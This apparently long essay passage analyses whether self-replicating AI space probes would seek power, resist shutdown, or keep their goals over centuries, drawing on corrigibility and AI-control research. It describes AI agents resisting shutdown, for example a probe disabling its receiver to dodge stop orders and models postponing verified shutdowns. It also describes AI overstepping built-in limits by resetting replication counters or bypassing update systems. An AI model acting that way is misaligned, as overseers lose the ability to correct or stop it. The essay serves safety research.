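The main reply to Gallow is Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), which also responds to Thorstad's earlier paper, *What power seeking theorems do not show*. Tarsney gives his agents random goals too, but compares positions by the range of outcomes, and of probability distributions over outcomes, that each allows. If one position offers everything another does and something more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose it. If it extends the range in every direction, the agent chooses it with probability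 1. Survival usually offers everything that death does and more, at least approximately, because a surviving agent could do nothing, with the same results as if it had died.

That last step fails in Gallow's model, because "the probe died" and "the probe survived and did nothing" are different worlds, and Sia might value one much more than the other. Both philosophers can be right about their own models, but I think Tarsney's fits the survey probe better. The probe scores outcomes by how much new data they contain, so being dead and being idle both score zero if neither yields any. Its values for different worlds also aren't independent, because a world with more new data always scores higher than one with less.

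But Tarsney also proves that we often can't rank an agent's options by power. A probe that spends ten years building a mine misses ten years of observations, so neither choice offers everything the other does. In such cases, we can't predict what the agent will choose without knowing more about its goal. He expects convergence to be more predictive for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, which fits an AI that has taken over the Earth far better than a small probe equipped with a drill.

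Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, questions the second premise. To say that resources "promote" a goal, he argues, one must say what they are better than. On the account he considers best among those based on probability, doing *A* rather than *B* promotes a goal *G* when:

P(*G* | *A*) > P(*G* | *B*)

Digging a mine may promote the survey compared with sitting idle, but may not compared with repairing the antenna. The claim that acquiring extreme amounts of resources promotes almost any goal is therefore incomplete, because it doesn't specify the alternative. Sharadin also suspects that any general reasons to acquire resources on that scale are very weak.

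An agent that maximises expected utility already compares each action with its alternatives, as Tarsney's agents do, so defenders of convergence can accept Sharadin's account. They would then have to show, for a particular goal and situation, that mining or copying itself would serve the goal better than anything else the agent could do.

### The same probe with four different goals

In an invented example, the survey probe can collect 1,000 units of new data at its present star. If it builds two copies of itself, it collects 100 fewer units there. Each copy has an even chance of reaching another star and collecting 1,000 units there, about a century later. For simplicity, the copies do not build more copies.

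| Goal | Expected score if it stays | Expected score if it copies itself | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbounded: all new data counts equally | 1,000 | 1,900 | Copies itself |
| Bounded: only data from this system counts | 1,000 | 900 | Stays |
| Discounted at 1% a year | 1,000 | 1,268 | Copies itself |
| Discounted at 5% a year | 1,000 | 907 | Stays |

Only the probe's goal differs between rows. Its intelligence and options are the same in each, and the options require the same resources. All four goals are wrong in the same way, since each rewards data instead of understanding.

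An unbounded goal is the dangerous kind because it can never be completed. If the copies could make copies, the second figure in the top row would keep growing as long as they found new stars. Even so, the probe copies itself only because copying takes few resources in this example. If the two copies took more than 1,000 units to build, the probe would stay, whatever its goal. Bostrom makes the same exception for agents that lack the technology to acquire resources easily.

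### How far ahead a discounting probe looks

A goal is discounted if later results count for less. At a rate *r*, something that happens *t* years from now keeps a fraction e^(−*rt*) of its weight. Territory can partly make up for this because it grows. Probes that spread in all directions at a fixed speed reach at most a sphere whose radius is proportional to time, so its volume grows as *t*³. If the payoff is proportional to the volume reached, its discounted value is:

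value(*t*) = *k* × *t*³ × e^(−*rt*)

Here *k* is a constant that includes the speed. The slope of this curve is *k* × *t*² × e^(−*rt*) × (3 − *rt*), which is zero when *t* = 3/*r*. The curve rises until then and falls afterwards, as discounting begins to outweigh growth. At a discount rate of 1% a year, the peak comes after 300 years, when probes travelling at 0.1c could be 30 light-years away. Faster probes would make the peak higher but wouldn't change when it occurs.

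An outcome 1,000 years away keeps about 0.005% of its weight. By then the sphere would be 37 times as large as at 300 years, but its discounted value would be about 3% of the peak. Bostrom points out that matter is not spread evenly through space. While probes are filling the flat disc of the Milky Way, their resources would grow more like *t*², so the peak would come earlier, at 200 years.

Bostrom explains why a probe with a 1% discount rate would not stop spreading after a few centuries. The gain from a probe launched 100 million years from now counts for almost nothing today, but so do the resources needed to launch it, because the same factor shrinks both. When the time comes to launch it, the agent at the frontier compares the resources it must use now with a gain fairly soon, just as the first probe did.

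Whether each new launch is worthwhile depends on the wait between using resources to make a copy and benefiting from it. In the example above, the wait is a century and copying breaks even at a discount rate of about 2.3% a year. If the same figures applied at every star, the probe's descendants would find each new launch worthwhile at any lower rate and might go on indefinitely, while at a higher rate the first probe would never start copying.

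A high discount rate would not protect the moon, however. An impatient probe would still have good reason to start turning it into a transmitter at once if doing so would advance the probe's goal within days.

### When the job is done

A goal like "Survey this system, then stop" is generally much safer, but the probe can never be completely certain that it has finished. Bostrom's example is an AI that has to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could count them again, check each one against the specifications, and then check the equipment it used. Each test adds less certainty than the last, but if testing has no downside for the AI and it has nothing better to do, it will keep testing and acquiring resources for more tests.

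The probe will stop checking its survey only if each check lowers its score. Suppose a correct survey adds 1,000 units to the score, there is a 1% chance that the survey contains an error, and each check halves that chance. The first check raises the expected score by 5 units, the second by 2.5, the third by 1.25 and the fourth by about 0.6. The probe therefore stops after three checks if the penalty for each is 1 unit, but never stops if there is no penalty. So the engineers would have to make the materials, energy and time it uses count against its score, and they could set those penalties wrong as well.

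An AI whose goal concerns only one place may still seize resources elsewhere. Bostrom argues that a superintelligence that cared only about its home planet would still have reasons to harvest resources from the rest of the cosmos. With them it could build computers to work out better uses for the planet, and defences to guard it. A survey probe could similarly decide that its archive needed protection from meteorites, and then from anything else that might disturb it.

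A deadline would help with some of this, since nothing the probe did after the deadline could improve its score. But the probe would then also have no reason to switch off its mines, so the engineers would have to make stopping part of the goal.

### A probe launched by an AI

The resources needed to expand into space would be much less of an obstacle for an AI that had already taken over the Earth, since it would have to build only the first self-replicating probe itself. Bostrom argues that the distant matter would justify building that probe even if the AI valued each extra ton very little.

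He also lists reasons why such an AI might not develop a technology. The AI might have no use for the technology, or it might discount the future steeply. Its final goal or an earlier binding commitment might rule the technology out. It might also judge that the technology could threaten its stability. If other powerful agents had already claimed the nearby stars, there might be no resources left for it to take.

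How much an AI would gain from a probe it could not supervise depends on where its goal can be met. A paperclip maximiser values a paperclip equally anywhere, so its probe never needs to report back. An AI that wanted only to count the sand on Boracay would benefit only if the probe sent something home or protected the island. Such help loses value with distance. A computer at Alpha Centauri would take more than four years to deliver even a finished answer, and computers farther away would take longer.

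An unsupervised probe is also a risk, because it might come to pursue something else. Let *p* be the probability that it keeps the AI's goal, *V* the value of what it would then achieve, *L* the AI's loss if it became a rival, and *C* the cost of launching it. The launch is worthwhile if:

*p* × *V* > (1 − *p*) × *L* + *C*

If a stray probe would only waste matter that the AI could not have reached otherwise, *L* is zero. Even a 1% chance of success would then justify sending the probe if *V* was more than a hundred times the value of the resources used. If the stray probe's descendants could return and take the AI's home system, and that loss was nine times *V*, the AI would need to be more than 90% sure that the probe would succeed.

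A paperclip maximiser would probably launch probes, since other systems contain far more matter than it could lose at home. Everything the sand counter values is on one island, so it would gain little from other systems and might refuse to build anything that could copy itself and come back.

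## Could its builders correct, stop or limit it?

The builders could send the probe an order, and it would eventually arrive, because the probe can't outrun a radio signal. But nobody has a proven way to make a capable probe obey. Limits built in before launch avoid the signal delay, but those most likely to hold would also remove abilities that make the probe worth sending.

### How long a correction takes

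The round trip for a signal, about 8.7 years at Alpha Centauri, is 200 years at a star 100 light-years away. If the probe is still flying, the order also has to catch up with it. Suppose mission control sends the order a time *D* after launch, and the probe moves away at a constant speed *v*. At time *t* after launch, the probe has travelled *v* × *t* and the order has travelled *c* × (*t* − *D*). The order arrives when these distances are equal:

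*t* = *D* / (1 − *v*/*c*)

Mission control also learns of any fault late. If something goes wrong at time *F*, the news has to travel back a distance of *v* × *F*, so it reaches Earth at *F* × (1 + *v*/*c*). An immediate reply then catches the probe at:

*t* = *F* × (1 + *v*/*c*) / (1 − *v*/*c*)

| Speed | An order sent in year 50 arrives in | Distance from Earth by then | A fault in year 10 gets a reply in |
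|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1c | year 56 | 5.6 light-years | year 12 |
| 0.5c | year 100 | 50 light-years | year 30 |
| 0.99c | year 5,000 | 4,950 light-years | year 1,990 |

These are years on Earth. At 0.99c, a clock on the probe would show only about 700 of the 5,000.

The table assumes that the probe keeps going. A probe that flew to Alpha Centauri at 0.1c and stopped there would arrive after 44 years, and an order sent in year 50 would reach it 4.4 years later. A very fast probe is almost impossible to correct in flight, but it also can't do much harm while it is moving, because it has to stop before it can dig or build.

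Copying makes the delay more serious. Suppose a probe at Alpha Centauri starts copying itself against its builders' wishes, and the number of copies doubles every year. The population grows about 20-fold while the stop order is on its way, and about 400-fold if we include the time the news took to reach Earth. At 100 light-years, even with a doubling time of ten years, the population doubles ten times while the order is in transit and 20 times in all, which turns one probe into about a million. Copies that had already left for other stars would each need a separate order, because a narrow radio beam aimed at the first star would miss them.

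### Would the probe obey?

Corrigibility is an agent's readiness to let its operators correct it or shut it down. Nate Soares and colleagues set out the requirements in 2015, and Thorstad (2026) restates them in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. A corrigible agent tolerates or assists attempts to alter it or turn it off, and does not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It also tends to repair broken safety measures, and it preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes. The repairs matter a great deal on a long flight, because a probe that merely tolerated correction might not fix a receiver destroyed by radiation.

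Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, sets a weaker requirement. The agent should shut down when someone presses a button, should not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and should otherwise pursue its goals competently. He proved that agents which meet some innocent-looking conditions will often fail at this. One condition is that the agent cares only about results, not about whether it tampered with the button to get them. Such an agent will reliably try to stop anyone pressing the button if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, and will press the button itself if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button pressed.

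Suppose the survey probe expects to send 1,000 more units of new data if it keeps running and none if it stops, and there is a 10% chance that Earth will order it to stop. Switching off its receiver raises its expected total from 900 to 1,000, so it would sacrifice up to 100 units to do so. It would then never receive the order, so it wouldn't have to refuse it. According to an earlier abstract of *The Shutdown Problem*, a more patient agent will sacrifice more to manipulate its shutdown button, which is a problem for a mission that has to plan a century ahead.

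One possible remedy is to make the agent unsure what its goal should be. In the Off-Switch Game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published in 2017, an AI tries to satisfy a person's preferences without knowing exactly what they are. The person's decision to switch it off is then useful evidence about those preferences. If the person is rational and fully informed, the AI never has a reason to avoid shutdown.

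People on Earth would be far from fully informed about another star. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when a human and an AI each know something the other doesn't. In one example, a woman knows whether her computer runs an old or a new operating system, and her AI knows which system its file-deleting code was written for. Matching code earns 3 points on the old system and 5 on the new one. Old code on the new system fails harmlessly and loses 1 point, while new code on the old system crashes the computer and loses 5. If the AI always asks before running the code, the best average they can achieve is 1 point. If it runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average is 1.75.

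An AI with exactly the same goals as its user can have a good reason to bypass the off switch. Garber and colleagues found that the human could safely have the final say if the AI could pass on everything it had observed, but a probe would observe far more than it could transmit. They also assumed that asking has no downside, whereas the probe would wait years for each answer. If a probe went ahead without permission, mission control could find it hard to tell whether it had the right goal.

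*The Veto Variable* points out that the agent must also be unsure of its objective to the right degree, and must regard human interventions as reasonably rational evidence about that objective. A survey probe that was certain it should maximise new data would learn nothing about its goal from a complaint.

Thorstad thinks all this makes shutdown look harder than it is. His dog would rather eat what it finds on walks, but drops it when told to. An order to stop is itself a warning that continuing could be very bad, and an agent that respects people's wishes will not be indifferent to disobeying them. Thorstad argues that an AI would ignore an emphatic warning of catastrophe only if it were badly confused about human preferences or largely unconcerned with them. The survey probe is unconcerned with them because it counts only data, but a probe built around something like today's language models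 might take them into account.

### Designs that would accept a stop order

Thornley's own solution is an agent that prefers one history to another only when both are the same length. It would prefer a good 50-year mission to a bad one, but would not prefer 100 years to 50, so it would have no reason to give anything up for extra time. Thorstad reports that in 2026 Cullen and colleagues trained agents in small grid worlds to behave this way. The agents chose between game lengths almost at random and collected nearly as many coins as each length allowed.

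Thorstad objects that neutrality reduces performance. In one of these worlds, an agent can extend the game from two steps to five and reach more coins. A fully neutral agent does so only half the time, however many more coins it could reach. This would be a serious defect in a probe that must keep itself running for decades before it can do anything useful. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) adds that Thornley's approach treats a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as if it were guaranteed. The paper instead offers a way to convert any goal into one that accepts updates.

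Penalising disobedience would not be enough for an agent with an unbounded goal, because a large enough gain in data could outweigh any finite penalty. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) names one alternative, non-Archimedean utilities, under which some things matter infinitely more than others. If accepting a shutdown mattered infinitely more than collecting data, no amount of data could compensate for blocking one.

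The probe's copies have to obey too. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) extends a proof of corrigibility to agents that create other agents. If training and planning are slightly imperfect, the proof bounds the probability of a violation but does not reduce it to zero. If 2 million probes each had an independent one-in-a-million chance of ignoring a stop order, the chance that at least one would ignore it is 86%, and a single replicator could start the process again.

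### An old message from people who may be gone

Even a probe willing to obey its builders would have to check whether an order came from them. The builders could keep a secret key for signing messages and give the probe a matching public key, which can check a signature but not produce one.

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested how AI models respond to this kind of check. They inserted stop orders into recorded software tasks and gave seven models a tool for verifying the signature. The models failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of cases, depending on the set of tasks. Failures were much more common in separate runs without signatures. On command-line tasks, Anthropic's Fable 5 failed to comply in 23% of cases without signatures, compared with none when it could check, and Qwen 3.8 27B failed in 47.5%, compared with 11.7%.

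The researchers also hid fake stop orders in files that the models read during their work, and the models again had no way to verify them. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32, while Qwen obeyed none. The models that obeyed real orders most often were generally also the most likely to obey fake ones.

Models did not always comply with an order after verifying it. In sessions recorded from real developers' work, 61% of the failures came after the model had confirmed the order was genuine. In another test, Kimi K3 verified a scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because its finished work was "unsubmitted". A survey probe could postpone a shutdown for a similar reason, since it would nearly always have unsent data.

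A signature also proves only that the sender had the key. An order would be more than four years old when it reached Alpha Centauri, and a century old at a star 100 light-years away. The probe could not know whether the agency still existed, whether someone had stolen the key, or whether codebreakers had learned to forge signatures since launch. It might also conclude that the senders would have changed their minds if they had seen its latest results.

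The builders could settle some of this in advance by telling the probe to accept any validly signed stop order, whoever sent it. A false order would then end one mission. They could require stronger proof, such as signatures from several independent keys, for an order to change the goal or build more probes.

The builders could also design the probe to stop unless it receives permission to continue. *The Law of Stop* (2026) argues that because nobody can guarantee a stop from inside the agent, regulators should rely on permissions granted beforehand and on external controls that work without its cooperation. A probe could, for instance, need a new permit from Earth before building each mine or copy of itself. If the agency went bankrupt or civilisation collapsed, the permits would stop arriving and the probe would stop building. But the probe would have to wait years for each permit, and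 Earth would be deciding on old information. The probe would also have to maintain all the controls itself at another star, whereas someone else can guard them on Earth.

### Replacing the AI by radio

The builders could try to replace the old AI instead of arguing with it. Hein and Baxter suggest transmitting an updated AI to a probe that has already arrived, which would be worthwhile if AI was improving quickly at home. Engineers already update spacecraft software remotely. An AI could also be transmitted back home or to a probe at a third star, in each case at the speed of light.

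They also suggest that a probe could send home a "world model", a simulation of the system it has explored. This would help with the earlier problem that nobody can train a probe at its destination. Engineers could test a replacement AI in the simulation before transmitting it, but they would be relying on a model built by the AI they wanted to replace.

A reader commenting on Centauri Dreams' *Future AI* (2019) raises the question of bandwidth. A one-terabyte AI would take about 250 years to send at 1,000 bits per second, or three months at a million bits per second.

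The old AI would also have to allow the new one to be installed, and it has the same reason to block a replacement as to block any other change to its goal. Engineers could put the update system on a separate computer that the AI cannot alter, but a probe with a factory could bypass that computer or leave it out of its copies. The update channel would also be a security weakness, since anyone who stole the keys could install their own AI.

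### Limits fixed before launch

Giving the probe a bounded task, such as surveying one star system, removes most of its reason to spread. This limit fails if the probe keeps gathering resources to check its work, or if it never learned the limit in training.

A cap on generations gives each copy a counter that starts one lower than its parent's, and a probe whose counter reads zero cannot build another. Ellery (2022), in *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines*, bases this on human cells, whose chromosomes lose part of their protective ends at each division. The cells stop dividing after about 50 divisions, which biologists call the Hayflick limit. Probes would need a lower limit, because 37 doublings from one probe would produce enough for every star in a galaxy of 100 billion stars. Ten doublings would produce only 1,024 probes.

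The builders would also have to limit how many copies each probe can make, or one long-lived probe could go on building indefinitely. *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?*, by Ellery and Eiben, describes lunar machines that each make two copies per generation, which gives about 2 million machines after 13 generations. If each machine could make only two copies in its lifetime, the total would be 16,383. Wear might limit copying anyway. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle (2004) expect a replicator to wear out or suffer damage after a finite number of copies.

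Ellery concludes that counters are vulnerable to "cancerous runaway". In 85–90% of human tumours, an enzyme rebuilds the ends of the chromosomes, so the cells never reach their division limit. A copying error could similarly disable a probe's counter, although error-correcting codes would make this less likely. An intelligent probe could also deliberately reset the counter, or design a probe without one, if more copies served its goal. A generation limit therefore suits a simple replicator much better than a paperclip maximiser.

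Restricting the probe's abilities would make such tampering harder. Ellery and Eiben would fix their machines' neural networks in advance to prevent them from learning. They would also let the machines receive messages but not send any to each other, so that they couldn't pool their computing power. This is plausible for simple robots on the Moon, although Ellery and Eiben admit that even there the circuits would need some adjustment after manufacture. But an interstellar Philosopher has to learn from what it finds, and a transmitter that can reach Earth can also reach another probe. Ellery (2025) says in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* that a replicating probe's AI must be capable enough to function but constrained in its ability to do harm. However, mining unfamiliar ores and building computers from them already requires many of the abilities that the builders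 would want to withhold.

Builders could also make copying depend on something from home. Ellery and Eiben's lunar machines would need sodium and chlorine, which are scarce on the Moon, so people could stop production by withholding shipments of salt. They note that this would not work on Mars, and Ellery rules out this kind of control for interstellar probes. The first probe could instead carry a fixed stock of some vital part. If it carried ten sealed processors and each copy needed one, it could make only ten copies, whatever its counters showed. Processors would suit this purpose because Hein and Baxter expect computing hardware to be difficult to make on site. The limit would hold until the probe learned to make processors or manage without them, which it might have centuries to attempt.

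Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, proposes giving an AI the primary goal of getting itself shut down, so that it would have no wish to evade this limit. It would do its assigned task only if it could not get itself shut down. The designers would put an off switch behind a barrier weak enough for an AI with any dangerous ability to cross. On a probe, this could work without a signal from Earth. However, Conitzer worries that the AI might first create other AIs to make sure it stayed off. He also expects people to be tempted to strengthen the barrier after an unwanted shutdown. If a probe switched itself off after a 44-year flight, its owners would be strongly tempted to do this when designing the next one.

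Finally, people could decide not to build replicators. Carl Sagan and William Newman argued in 1983 that any wise civilisation would refrain, because a mutated probe might turn the whole Galaxy into copies of itself. Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, sides with Tipler, who thought that engineers could build in restrictions that make faulty copies fail as soon as they are made. Wiley assumes that at least a tenth of technological societies would send such probes, and Ellery thinks it is unrealistic to expect societies to forgo such useful machines.

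Abstention is the only limit here that does not rely on the probe, but everyone would have to keep to it. A single launch could undo it permanently because, as Wiley points out, the probes could continue after the society that sent them had died. A ban on replicators would also not cover a Founder, which could damage a planet without copying itself and might be able to design a replicator after arriving.

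None of these limits would restrain an AI that launched a probe for its own purposes, unless it chose to adopt them. It might adopt them to keep the probe from becoming a rival, but they would then protect the AI's goal rather than people. The AI would also face the same signal delays as a human mission control.

### What space law requires

No treaty specifically forbids launching a self-replicating probe or one that can set its own goals. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes states responsible for their national space activities, including those of private companies, which states must authorise and keep under "continuing supervision". The treaty does not define supervision for a probe whose signals take years to arrive. It also requires states to avoid harmful contamination of celestial bodies, and to consult other countries first if they have reason to think a mission could interfere harmfully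 with those countries' space activities.

The launching state must enter the probe in a national register and report it to the United Nations, and the state of registry keeps jurisdiction over it in space. Under the Liability Convention of 1972, a launching state must pay for damage on the Earth's surface even if it was not at fault, but it is liable for damage to another country's spacecraft in space only if it was at fault. The convention covers harm to people and property, so nobody could claim compensation for damage to a moon that has no owner.

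The legal status of copies is unclear. The convention counts a spacecraft's component parts as part of the object a state launched, but does not mention new spacecraft that the original builds from local rock. A court could hold the launching state responsible for all the copies or none of them. If an AI launched the original without permission, the country the spacecraft took off from would still count as a launching state.

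## Would the goal stay the same for centuries?

A probe could probably store its goal for centuries without error, because engineers already know how to protect data. It is much less certain that the probe would keep acting on that goal. An AI that learns can come to pursue something else even if the stored goal remains intact.

The survey probe here travels alone and builds no copies, since copying brings errors of its own that can build up over generations.

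### Protecting the record

The simplest protection is to store everything three times and trust the majority. Suppose each copy of a bit has a probability *p* of flipping during some interval, from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. The majority is wrong only if at least two copies flip. Exactly two flip with probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*) and all three with probability *p*³, which adds up to:

P(majority wrong) = 3*p*² − 2*p*³

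If *p* is one in a thousand, the majority is wrong about three times in a million.

This works only if the computer repairs the damage after each interval by overwriting the copy that disagrees. After 1,000 intervals, a single copy of the bit would have a 43% chance of being wrong. With three copies, the chance of error would be 40% without repairs and 0.3% with them. So some part of the probe has to keep running throughout the voyage to compare the copies.

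Real memory is far more reliable than this. Suppose the probe's AI takes up one terabyte and each bit has a one in 100 billion chance of flipping each day, which is in the range of ordinary computer memory on Earth. Over 500 years, a single copy would pick up about 15 million wrong bits. Three copies repaired daily would have about a 1 in 2,300 chance of picking up even one.

The probe would face more radiation in interstellar space than on Earth, where the atmosphere and magnetic field stop most cosmic rays. It would also lose the protection of the solar wind, which keeps some cosmic rays out of the solar system. At 0.1c, the thin gas between the stars would hit the probe as further radiation. The error rate would depend on chips and shielding that nobody has designed yet, but extra copies can compensate for a much higher rate. If bits flipped a thousand times as often as in the last example,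 three copies would pick up about 440 wrong bits in 500 years, but five copies would have only about a 1 in 70,000 chance of picking up even one.

Some codes are more efficient than plain repetition, as Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) point out in *AGI and Lock-In*, a study of how long AI could keep a goal or an institution fixed. For long messages, the best codes can make errors as rare as desired with only modest extra storage. Calculations need protection too, because a processor can make mistakes even when its data is correct. The standard remedy, which von Neumann analysed in 1952, is to run each step on several pieces of hardware and pass on the most common answer.

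All these methods depend on errors occurring independently. One particle can upset several neighbouring bits, so engineers would keep the copies on separate chips. They could do little about a rare one-milligram grain of dust, which at 0.1c would hit with the energy of about 100 kilograms of TNT. On Earth, people can store copies on different continents, but all the copies on a single probe are within a few metres of each other. Such a collision would probably end the mission without changing the probe's goal.

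Radiation also damages chips permanently, and no error-correcting code can recover data once too many copies are lost. Over several centuries, the supply of working spare chips is likely to matter more than flipped bits.

### The case for a goal that lasts

Finnveden and colleagues argue that artificial general intelligence would make it possible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. They say little about how likely anyone is to build such institutions.

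Part of their case is that people could store whole minds instead of written instructions. Nobody can work out what the Bible's writers would have thought about a new technology, because they didn't write down enough of their views. A stored AI could answer such questions. The survey probe's builders could save a complete copy of the AI at launch, and centuries later the probe could run that copy and ask how it would apply the goal to something unexpected.

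An AI also need not change for the reasons people do. Human values shift with hunger, age and social pressure. Developers who understood how training forms an AI's goals could avoid building in most of these causes of change.

Finnveden and colleagues are more confident that information could be preserved than that an AI would keep its goal, and they admit that they cannot identify and rule out every source of drift. Error correction guarantees that a computer stores data and runs programs correctly, but it doesn't help if running the program correctly changes the goal.

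Learning could change an AI's goal. Human values seem to be spread across many habits, intuitions and patterns of thought, and an AI's may be too. In that case, it might not be able to learn without altering its goal, as it could if the goal were stored in a separate file. Suppose the survey probe keeps adjusting its neural network during the flight, and for forty years nearly all its successes are repairs. Each adjustment makes it slightly better at maintenance. By the time it arrives, it might treat keeping itself in perfect order as the purpose of the mission and put off any observation that could scratch a lens. Unlike the agents that learned to hoard shields in training, the probe would have acquired its new goal after leaving Earth. Researchers have begun to measure goal drift in language-model agents, though over much shorter periods.

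Engineers could prevent this kind of drift by freezing the network at launch. The probe could still write notes and read them later, but it would be much worse at mastering anything new, which is a large part of a Philosopher's job.

### What a lone probe could afford

The methods in *AGI and Lock-In* for limiting drift suit an institution with plenty of computers. Several would also work on a probe, at least some of the time.

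| Method | Could a small, isolated probe use it? |
|---|---|
| Reset the AI to its original copy | Yes. It needs only storage, but the AI loses its experience unless it keeps notes |
| Put a decision to several fresh copies and compare their answers | Yes, if there is time for the copies to take turns on one computer |
| Have a less experienced copy approve the main AI's plans | Yes for rare, major decisions. Constant supervision would use much of its computing power |
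| Keep retesting the AI in simulated situations | Only with short tests, since simulating decades of experience takes too much computing |
| Inspect the AI's internal workings for signs of a new goal | Only if researchers develop much better tools before launch |
| Avoid ideas and discoveries that might change the goal | An Explorer could. A Philosopher's mission is to look for them |

Having the copies take turns matters because every extra computer would add a great deal of weight. A probe in orbit could easily spend a month consulting nine copies about whether to mine a moon, but one flying past a planet at 0.1c would not have time.

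The copies would also need to learn about the situation before judging it, and how they learned about it might sway them. Finnveden and colleagues therefore suggest giving each copy the evidence and arguments in a different order. If the copies still disagree, the institution can choose an option that is certainly not catastrophic, which for the probe would usually mean leaving the moon alone. But a majority vote removes only random differences between copies, so it would not correct a wrong goal that the AI learned in training, because every copy would share it.

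Resets have a weakness too. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that experience will shift the probe's goal. Over a century, the chance of at least one shift is 63%, with or without yearly resets to the original copy. The resets would stop any shift from lasting longer than a year, but a probe whose goal had shifted would have a reason to disable the next reset, because it would erase the new goal.

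The longest forecasts in *AGI and Lock-In* also depend on conditions that a probe would not meet. Finnveden and colleagues are most confident about a civilisation that stays on Earth for millions of years, partly because it could give up technological progress and philosophical enquiry. They also assume that its AI had the right goal from the start. Keeping a goal for a few centuries is far easier than keeping it for a million years, but the probe would be alone in unfamiliar surroundings throughout.

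### When the world no longer fits the goal

A discovery can also leave a goal without a clear meaning. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers an agent whose goal refers to things in its ontology, its model of what the world contains. If the agent adopts a better model, the things its goal refers to may not be in it. One of his examples is an agent that has to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are neither fundamental nor clearly defined objects, it no longer has an obvious way to judge how well a situation meets its goal.

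De Blanc proposed a way to translate the goal. The agent looks for a map φ that links each state in the new model to one or more states in the old one, with a probability for each. The value of a new state *s* is then the average value of the old states *o* that it maps to:

U_new(*s*) = Σ φ(*o* | *s*) × U_old(*o*)

The agent chooses φ, and a second map in the other direction, so that the two models agree as closely as possible. They should predict the same sensor readings. If the agent translates a state into the other model, predicts the result of an action there and translates the result back, it should get about the same answer as it would in the original model.

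He tested this on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor it believes has four squares, then discovers that there are five. In the best of ten runs, the program matched the two ends correctly and split the new middle square almost evenly between the old second and third squares. Only the right-hand end square had any value, as most people would expect. If the goal had been to stand on the third square, the same matching would have given the new middle square a value of about 0.5 and the fourth square a value of 1. The agent would then have gone to the fourth square, and it is hard to say whether that would have been right.

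De Blanc called his method ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states and requires too much computation for large ones, so it could not translate a probe's goal at another star.

An agent can avoid the problem if its goal refers only to its own inputs and outputs, which will still exist whatever physics discovers. De Blanc found this unsatisfactory because people care about the world, and such an agent may manipulate the signal instead of changing the world. Similarly, the survey probe's count of unpredictable bits would still be usable after a scientific revolution, but the probe could raise the count by recording static.

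A better instruction, such as "do not disturb living things", is more fragile. The probe might find a mineral film that grows and copies its own patterns but has no cells. Its builders never decided whether such a thing counts as alive, so the original goal does not settle whether the probe may disturb it. The probe could ask Earth and wait, or consult the copy of itself stored at launch, although that copy would have even less information about the film. If the probe decides that the film is not alive and starts digging, it is unclear whether its goal has changed. Finnveden and colleagues regard shifts in meaning like this as an especially difficult kind of drift.

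### A probe that rewrites itself

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) explains how the self-rewriting program that Hein and Baxter suggest for a Philosopher's brain would work. A Gödel machine has two parts, one that acts in the world and one that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe its hardware, its starting code, its utility function and what it knows about its environment. The machine switches to a replacement program only after finding a proof that switching now would yield more expected utility than carrying on unchanged. Carrying on would include searching for something better, so the proof also shows that waiting is not worthwhile.

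The machine may replace its utility function, but only if it can prove that the new one is better according to the old one. The survey probe could adopt a formula that ranked all outcomes in the same order and took half as long to compute. It would not adopt the goal of understanding the planets, because a probe with that goal would send fewer unpredictable bits. Another design, in *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), supplies the utility function as read-only data. This protects the formula, but the probe could still come to interpret its terms differently.

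Schmidhuber accepts that a Gödel machine must ignore any improvement it cannot prove. At an unexplored star it could prove very little, because its builders could not have written reliable axioms about a place they had never seen.

Proof is also difficult to use when the machine has to rely on a new version of itself. Suppose the probe acts only when it can prove that an action is safe, and it is due to install a successor that follows the same rule. It must first prove that any action the successor proves safe really is safe. If both use the same logic, the probe has to prove in advance that its own proofs of safety are correct.

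A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 makes this impossible. It applies to any formal system that can handle basic arithmetic. If such a system can prove "if I can prove this statement, then it is true", it can also prove the statement itself. A probe that accepted "if I can prove that dismantling the moon is safe, then it is safe" could therefore prove that dismantling the moon is safe, even if it isn't. If the probe accepted the same principle for every action, its safety check would approve them all.

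Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied this to self-modifying agents in 2013 and called it the Löbian obstacle. Hibbard (2014) explains in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that each agent can prove the consistency only of a logic weaker than its own, so every successor has to use a weaker logic than its parent. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) suggests one way round this: let the successor prove theorems but not act. For a machine that rewrites itself, that could mean putting some parts of its code off limits.

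The obstacle may matter less for a real probe than it first appears. Hibbard notes that AI has moved from logic to statistical learning, and today's models do not prove their actions safe before taking them. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) offers logics meant to avoid the problem. In *Seeking Collaborators*, the AI researcher Abram Demski reports a limited result for agents that reason under uncertainty with bounded computing power. A commenter replying to that post says probabilistic results seem strong enough to make the approach through Löb's theorem less interesting.

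But trust based on probability adds a small risk with each upgrade. If every upgrade had a 1% chance of altering the goal, the goal would have about a 40% chance of changing at least once over 50 upgrades.

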